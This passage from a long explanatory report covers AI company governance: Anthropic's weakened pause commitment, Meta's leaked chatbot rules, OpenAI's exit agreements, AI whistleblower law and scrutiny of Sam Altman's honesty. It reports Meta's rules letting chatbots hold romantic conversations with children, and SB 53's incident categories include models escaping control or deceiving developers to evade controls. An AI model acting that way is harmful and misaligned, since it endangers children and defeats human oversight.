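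The argument from impossibility is weak, because the promise to pause was made for exactly the case in which Anthropic could not build the safeguards. The argument from competition is stronger. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and some of its ability to do safety research. But this was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and rejected other companies' risks as an excuse. Anthropic had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, since by its own account the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

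Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must delay if it has or will soon have such a model, is clearly ahead of everyone else, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In a close race with one careless rival, which seems at least as likely, it has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic points out that it can still pause whenever it likes, as can every other company.

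In return, Anthropic made firmer promises about disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and share the complete version with at least 200 employees. An outside firm must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than the old one, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop when it reports a danger.

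### Meta's rules for chatbots

The White House signatories also promised to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg apologised to families who said social media had harmed their children, and told them Meta invested heavily so that nobody else would go through what they had. Parents could reasonably have expected Meta to take the same care with chatbots, though he wasn't talking about them.

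In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

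Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The evidence for the rules is therefore about as strong as it could be, because they appear in an internal document that the company accepts is authentic. Stone's explanation is harder to believe. One employee can write a bad example by mistake, but several departments had approved this document. Their approval doesn't show that Zuckerberg had read it. The document also doesn't show how often chatbots had such conversations with children. Finding that out would take chat logs or tests by researchers using teenagers' accounts.

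Meta's internal rules allowed what the company said it prohibited, whereas most gaps between policy and practice involve staff ignoring good rules. A reviewer who read only Meta's published policies would have missed the discrepancy.

### Broken promises and rewritten ones

xAI's promise was still in force when the deadline passed in May 2025, so xAI broke it. Anthropic instead withdrew its promise to pause before having to act on it, announced the change and gave its reasons. There is no public evidence that it trained or released a model when its policy required a pause. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that ending the commitments openly showed more integrity than silently breaking them later, and this is surely right.

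But a company that revises a policy openly can still let down people who relied on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Some outsiders say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding. Anyone who joined Anthropic or argued for lighter regulation because of that promise cannot now undo the decision.

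A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be very expensive, because a company would probably pause without a promise if pausing were cheap. That is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise. In a contract, the other party normally has to agree to a change, but a safety framework has no other party. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust about a revision but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Six months' notice would help, as would a rule that the old version still applies to any model already in training. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish frameworks but largely let them decide what to promise.

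OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers for a 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. If each company may relax its rules because another has, the least careful company ends up setting the standard for all of them.

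### The 2026 ratings

The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The institute asks a panel of AI academics and governance experts to grade companies on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and the harm their products already cause. Fortune (2025) reported that, for the December 2025 edition, the panel used published material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered.

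The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. On a scale where an A is worth 4, their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France all received failing grades.

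| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Safety index, July 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google as a whole) | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D (1.06) | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | D (1.23) | F, seventh of nine |

Wang and colleagues' percentages reflect whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised in 2023, while the index panel's grades reflect how good it judges the company's safety work to be, including work the company never promised to do. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral examiner, though its panel gave a failing grade to the company founded by Musk, one of the institute's largest past donors.

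An overall grade can also hide a change in one important promise. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, but its score rose by 0.02.

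## 2024 to 2026: Exit agreements, whistleblowers and new legal protection

In May 2024, anonymous sources told Fortune that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team the resources it was due. That same month, the public learned what former OpenAI employees could lose by criticising the company.

### What departing staff had to sign

Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. Departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and could not acknowledge the promise, according to her article, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

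Companies often pay departing staff for this kind of silence, and anyone who turns the money down is no worse off. OpenAI offered leavers only what they already owned. Piper's second article, on 22 May, included a separation letter that told them to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units, as the blogger Hasnain quotes it. In two cases Piper reviewed, people had only seven days to sign long and complicated papers.

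OpenAI could also pressure former employees less openly, by stopping them from selling their equity. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI broad power to do this. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended on sales that the company organised. A former employee could keep equity worth $2 million on paper and never be able to sell it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The secrecy clause kept those who did sign from telling researchers who were deciding whether to join OpenAI about the arrangement, and it made former employees' silence look like satisfaction.

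### Who signed what

Before Altman apologised, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman went further the next day in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He also said he had not known about the provision.

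Some of the signatures that Piper found are more damaging than others. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023. That signature alone doesn't support Gizmodo's claim that the leak suggested he knew about the clause. An email explaining the clause to him, or a complaint from a departing employee, would be much better evidence.

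Kwon's position is more awkward. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". But the letter with his signature stated the condition in a single sentence. He may have approved a template without reading it, but that is a weak defence because he had been the company's top lawyer.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took back any equity, but that addresses only part of the complaint, because a company never has to carry out a threat if people obey it.

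### How OpenAI and Anthropic released people

Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI sent its former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. It promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Outsiders had trouble checking whether OpenAI had contacted everyone, because anyone it missed would still have been bound to secrecy.

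Anthropic, which its founders had presented as the more careful company, had used similar terms. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread a few days later that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and that this conflicted with its mission. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June, would let people say they had signed, and would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

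McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, which makes its practice much milder than OpenAI's. He described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, but Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic made its admission only after an outsider raised the matter publicly, and by its own account it started changing its contracts two weeks after Piper's article.

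### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, and six of the others withheld their names. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them much, they argued, because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes this passage as a fair description of the gap. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

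1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise these concerns openly with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

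Anyone with a copy of a company's contracts could check whether it follows the first principle. The fourth is much more demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an anonymous internal process once an adequate one existed, but they did not define what would count as that process failing. An employee may sincerely believe it failed even if the board carefully considered the warning before rejecting it.

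OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The hotline met only part of the second principle, because it led to the company and not to a regulator or independent body. The signatories did not describe any particular incident, which made their warning easy to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relays their broader charges that OpenAI put growth and profits first and used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. Confidentiality agreements would explain the missing detail, but readers still had to take the signatories' word.

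### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. They also said the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Neither point settles whether the earlier agreements were legal.

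The SEC was a good choice of regulator for the whistleblowers. Under its Rule 21F-17, a company breaks the law by imposing an agreement that would stop someone from talking to the SEC, even if the company never enforces it and nobody stays silent because of it. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, and that one ended in an $18 million penalty. They also cite a Government Accountability Office finding that broad confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are.

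However, the SEC enforces securities law. An employee could tell it that OpenAI had misled investors about a safety test, but a warning that a model was dangerous would be outside its remit if nobody had deceived investors.

### What SB 53 requires of companies

California went further when Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires AI companies to publish safety plans and be truthful about them, so it is unusually relevant to gaps between what they say and what they do. Officials cannot use it to block a release.

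The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" one, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

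SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model no later than its release. A company that delayed its report today, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably be breaking the law if the model was large enough. The law exempts models shared mainly for evaluation, but calling a public release "experimental" would probably not qualify it.

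The rule most relevant to a leader's honesty bans "materially false or misleading" statements. It applies to what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and to what a large developer says about following its own framework. A company can break the rule with a statement that is literally true but misleading. The rule also applies to private statements, so a false assurance to a regulator would count.

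The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive tells a reporter that the company has tested its new model for help with biological weapons, but the tests never took place. If the head of testing had sent her a written report that they were complete, the exception would probably apply. If she had carelessly assumed they were complete, she might have spoken in good faith, but a court could well find her statement unreasonable, and it could then break the law.

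The ban is also narrow because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The ban would not cover Altman's statements about his equity or Musk's about why he signed the pause letter.

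Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers and far less for the others. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A fine that size will not deter these companies, though a public finding that they misled people about catastrophic risk might.

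Companies can also be penalised for failing to follow their own frameworks, so their once-voluntary promises now have some legal force. Unfortunately this rewards vagueness, because a company that writes "we will run these four tests before release" takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate evaluations" does not. SB 53 would also permit Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, as long as Anthropic published the change and its reasons in time.

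### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

Few incidents will qualify, so a company could have alarming ones that it doesn't have to report. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

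The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. Secrecy is sensible while a security flaw is unfixed, but it prevents journalists and investors from comparing a leader's reassurances with what the company told the state.

### Deciding whether to speak

An employee who thinks a leader is misleading people about a danger needs to know whether the law protects them, and whether it covers reports to the person or organization they plan to tell. The table compares SB 53 with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill before Congress since 2025, and with the EU's rules. Under all three, an employee can be wrong about the facts and still be protected, as long as their belief was reasonable.

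| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws |
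| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act | The company or a public authority, and sometimes the public |
| Remedy | A court order against retaliation, legal fees, and remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Set by national law, and the employer must justify any punishment |

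SB 53's most obvious weakness is its definition of who is covered. The definition fits a member of a safety team, but probably not an accountant who notices that the team's budget has disappeared. The legislature also removed contractors late in the process. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

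"Illusion" is a bit harsh, because other employees still have California's older whistleblower law. It protects those who report a violation of law to the government or to their superiors, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of SB 53 itself. So the accountant could not safely report a danger that was legal, but he would be protected if he reported that the company had lied about its safety tests, because SB 53 makes certain false statements illegal.

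SB 53 also forbids companies from using contracts to stop covered employees from using these channels. OpenAI's old exit agreement would be illegal today to the extent that it kept a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. SB 53 would not stop a company from asking that researcher never to criticise it in a newspaper.

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must provide monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must see the reports at least every quarter, except any who are accused in them. A channel like this could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they learned of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review through Murati's screenshots, though most of the other complaints about Altman would not have qualified.

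### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

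SB 53 helps with this kind of dispute by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order the company to suspend the dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. But the executive's concerns were about children and a consumer product, and these probably would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

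### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2025). According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts seems to have won some interest from Republicans, who had sometimes seen whistleblower laws as a Democratic, pro-labour cause.

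Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This is probably the protections' best chance of becoming law, because Congress has to pass the defence bill. On 3 August Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted.

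The main advantage of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* over SB 53 is that it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger does not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The company could not use her contract to force her into private arbitration or make her give up these rights.

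The bill has important gaps, though. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill's first category covers only violations of federal law. Much of the law written for frontier AI comes from the states, so an employee who reported a false statement that broke SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a danger or broke some federal law. The bill would make silencing agreements unenforceable, but it would not penalise companies for writing them, which the SEC does. It also leaves out unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off.

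The bill also leaves a gap on equity, which gave OpenAI's exit agreement its force. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year loses her job and wins her case two years later. Double back pay would bring her $1.6 million. If the company had also cancelled $2 million of her vested equity, she would have to persuade a court that the bill's general wording on retaliation and damages covered the loss. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names such cancellations as retaliation. They are hardly neutral, since one of them, Karl Koch, runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, but the proposal would cost an honest employer nothing.

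The bill also would not pay rewards to people who come forward. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees may still have protection under financial law, for example if a listed company breaks securities law when marketing its technology.

Congress could also take away whistleblower protections. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The final wording would determine whether its whistleblower rules survived, and employees who relied on them could end up with less protection than before.

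### The EU's exception for going public

The EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which member states carry out through their own laws, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive protects people who go to the press if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. It also protects people who go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose them to retaliation. This is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, but adds a deadline.

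A report must still concern a breach of EU law, so unregulated dangers don't qualify. Most frontier AI researchers also work in the United States. They can report to EU authorities, but they cannot count on a European court to get their jobs back if they are fired.

### The press and outside safety groups

American law gives whistleblowers much less protection. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group, which the company said violated its policies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote afterwards that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private organisations. He added that it "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety groups (quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings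 raise awkward questions*).

Employers have a serious case for keeping it that way. Criminals may be able to use a document about a model's weaknesses to exploit them, and a description of a company's infrastructure could help a foreign government steal the model. A safety group may have poor security or a donor who competes with the company. Staff may stop writing down their doubts if any memo could end up in a newspaper, which would leave directors and regulators with less evidence. The attorney general can check a disclosure while keeping it secret. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, though it argues that SB 53 does not do enough for whistleblowers.

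These arguments justify protecting dangerous details and real trade secrets. They are much weaker when a company wants to hide that it skipped a test or forbade former staff to criticise it. An employee can usually reveal that a test never took place without revealing how to build the model. The official who receives a warning may also lack the expertise to judge it, or the power to act on a danger that is legal. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the employee may be unable to show the public that the state did nothing.

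OpenAI's exit agreement is a good argument for some legal protection. The clause had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI dropped it within about a week of Piper's article, before any regulator had intervened. Her sources could have lost their equity for helping her. An American version of the EU's rule would have let them speak more safely, if they had gone to an authority first, waited three months and left out any technical secrets. But it would also have needed to cover practices that were harmful but legal, since the exit agreement may not have broken any law apart from the SEC's rule.

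## January to May 2026: The press and a trial examine Altman's honesty

Piper's articles exposed a single contract clause. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a broader investigation of Altman's honesty in *The New Yorker*. A month later, lawyers questioned Altman and his former colleagues under oath about his honesty. By then, a quarrel over a military contract had given people a new reason to compare his words with his actions.

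### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US military integrated into its most sensitive work. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human control. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, reported that the Pentagon denied wanting to do either. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop the restrictions.

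Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also told employees that the government was willing to write such limits into a contract with OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for classified military systems, according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

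Altman announced late that night that the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's red lines, which were similar to Anthropic's (Axios, *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, 2026). He asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The next day, OpenAI claimed that its contract was better protected than any earlier contract for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

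But OpenAI had also agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, a standard that Anthropic had rejected. That standard rules out only what is illegal, and much of the law on surveillance was written before the technology existed. For example, an agency might use AI to combine legally purchased location records for millions of people, which most people would call mass surveillance even if a court did not.

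By Monday 2 March Altman was changing OpenAI's Pentagon contract. He said the company shouldn't have rushed, that he had been trying to calm the dispute, and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Additions to the contract would make clear that nobody could use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on OpenAI's services, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026).

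Marantz later described the episode as Altman standing with Anthropic in public while privately negotiating for the same contract. That is a little unfair, because agreeing with a rival's limits did not commit Altman to stay out of the bidding, and he told his own employees about the talks before he announced a deal. Still, his support helped Anthropic mainly by suggesting that other companies would also refuse the Pentagon's terms. Axios had pointed out that replacing Claude would become much harder if other leading companies insisted on the same limits. OpenAI's deal removed that obstacle the same day.

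The wording of the contract is a better reason for complaint. Altman said on Friday that the contract contained the limits, and on Monday he was adding language about domestic surveillance. He explained that the additions only spelled out what both sides already meant. He may be right, but an outsider would need the full text of both versions to check.

### How Farrow and Marantz worked

The *New Yorker* published its 16,000-word article on 6 April. The two reporters had worked on it for more than a year and spoken to over a hundred people with close connections to Altman. They also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, they told the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

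The New Yorker's reporters started with Altman's dismissal in 2023 and obtained memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about him, including Sutskever's and some by Dario Amodei. The reporters called these "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's notes are important because he left OpenAI around the end of 2020. If he wrote them while he worked there, they cannot be based on the screenshots that Murati gave Sutskever three years later. But he was already in conflict with Altman by the time he left, and he now runs a competitor.

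### What the article added

The most alarming new story concerned what Farrow and Marantz call a plan from OpenAI's earlier years. Farrow says the company's leaders discussed selling AGI to the highest international bidder and playing China, Russia and the United States off against each other. Some employees threatened to quit, and one told the reporters that the idea was insane. OpenAI replied that it was one of many ideas and never went ahead. Marantz said the company also defended itself by saying it had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it. Considering a terrible idea and dropping it isn't dishonest, but this was a strange idea for a charity that had promised to benefit humanity.

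Another story bears more directly on Altman's honesty. According to someone who was there, before Amodei left, Altman called him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, into a room and accused them of working against him. He named another executive as his source. They fetched the executive, who denied having said it, and Altman then denied having said so himself. If this account is accurate, Altman contradicted himself within minutes in front of several people, which is hard to explain as a change of mind. The executive could confirm or refute the account, and is a better witness than either Amodei.

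Farrow also described a dispute that outsiders could settle from two public announcements and a contract, without relying on anyone's memory. In early 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive right to provide certain models, and on the same day announced a deal with Amazon. The Amazon announcement promised a new technical design that would avoid a conflict with Microsoft's rights. Microsoft executives told the reporters privately that the deal was impossible without the models covered by those rights, though Microsoft then said publicly that it understood OpenAI knew its legal obligations.

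The article also covered Altman's politics. Biden administration officials said he had visited the White House often and told them their executive order on AI did not go far enough. After Trump returned to office, Altman worked closely with an administration that wanted to speed up AI. Farrow now calls him, more or less, the "no regulation guy", while acknowledging that Altman would dispute this.

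### What it could not prove

Both reporters said they found no smoking gun. They found many smaller episodes, some of them trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to have been a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. A story like this shows little by itself, but a majority of the people the reporters interviewed said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them.

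Many of those people spoke anonymously, as the journalist Robert Wright noted in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026). Reporters often have to promise anonymity, and OpenAI's old exit agreement shows why former staff might ask for it. But readers can't tell how many of the hundred saw something themselves, how many heard it from each other, or how many now work for a rival.

Farrow's opinion of Altman is milder than the article's reputation suggests. He doesn't consider Altman a villain, but thinks he dislikes conflict, works out what the other person wants to hear, and often believes what he is saying at the time. If Farrow is right, many of the statements people complain about were not lies, but directors and regulators would still have to check Altman's statements just as carefully.

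Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating serious allegations about Altman's private life, which had circulated in the industry for years, and found no evidence for them. Nearly a dozen officials, investors and rivals had telephoned Farrow to pass the allegations on, and many people treated them as common knowledge. Farrow said that intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk paid, had been pushing the claims. Musk declined an interview, though other intermediaries responded to some of the points. Farrow thought the rumours had made it harder for people to see the better-founded criticism of Altman.

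### How Altman answered

In interviews with the reporters, Altman described himself as a people pleaser, admitted that this had caused problems and said he had changed over time. He also argued that his views had changed because circumstances had. Farrow thought that argument was not totally unfair.

Early on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. That afternoon, he replied to the New Yorker article in a blog post and shared a photograph of his family, which he hoped would discourage the next attacker, TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. He also wrote that he was not proud of being conflict averse, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, and that this had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI",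 according to The Decoder.

Altman's anger after the attack is understandable, but it has no bearing on whether the article was accurate. His admission that he is conflict-averse is more useful, because a conflict-averse chief executive will tend to tell two rival colleagues what each wants to hear, which is what Murati and Sutskever said he did. He has not conceded that this made him dishonest.

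Some readers thought the article was about the wrong thing. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argued that the industry would make the same demands "no matter who wears the industry crown". This is partly true, since the same competitive pressure led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. But competition did not force anyone to tell a board that a model needed no safety review. The AI critic Gary Marcus drew a more practical conclusion in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. He asked whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack. He suggested outside review, which would be a good idea even if the chief executive were completely honest.

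### Musk's claims

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland at the end of April. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust (roughly, diverting his donations from their charitable purpose). He wanted about $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charity, the two men removed from their posts, and OpenAI's conversion undone. Microsoft was a co-defendant, and all the defendants denied the claims. Brockman, who had asked in private notes in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

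Judge Gonzalez Rogers said during the second week that the case came down to which people the jurors believed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted her and likewise said that neither side had produced a decisive document. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, therefore spent much of his time on Altman's character.

### The cross-examination

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, then whether he always told the truth and whether he had misled people he worked with. Altman avoided a direct answer for a while before saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

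Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others, according to The Standard. DW described them as a former board member who spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" and seven former officials. The Mendocino Voice (2026) named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as four who had testified under oath. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it.

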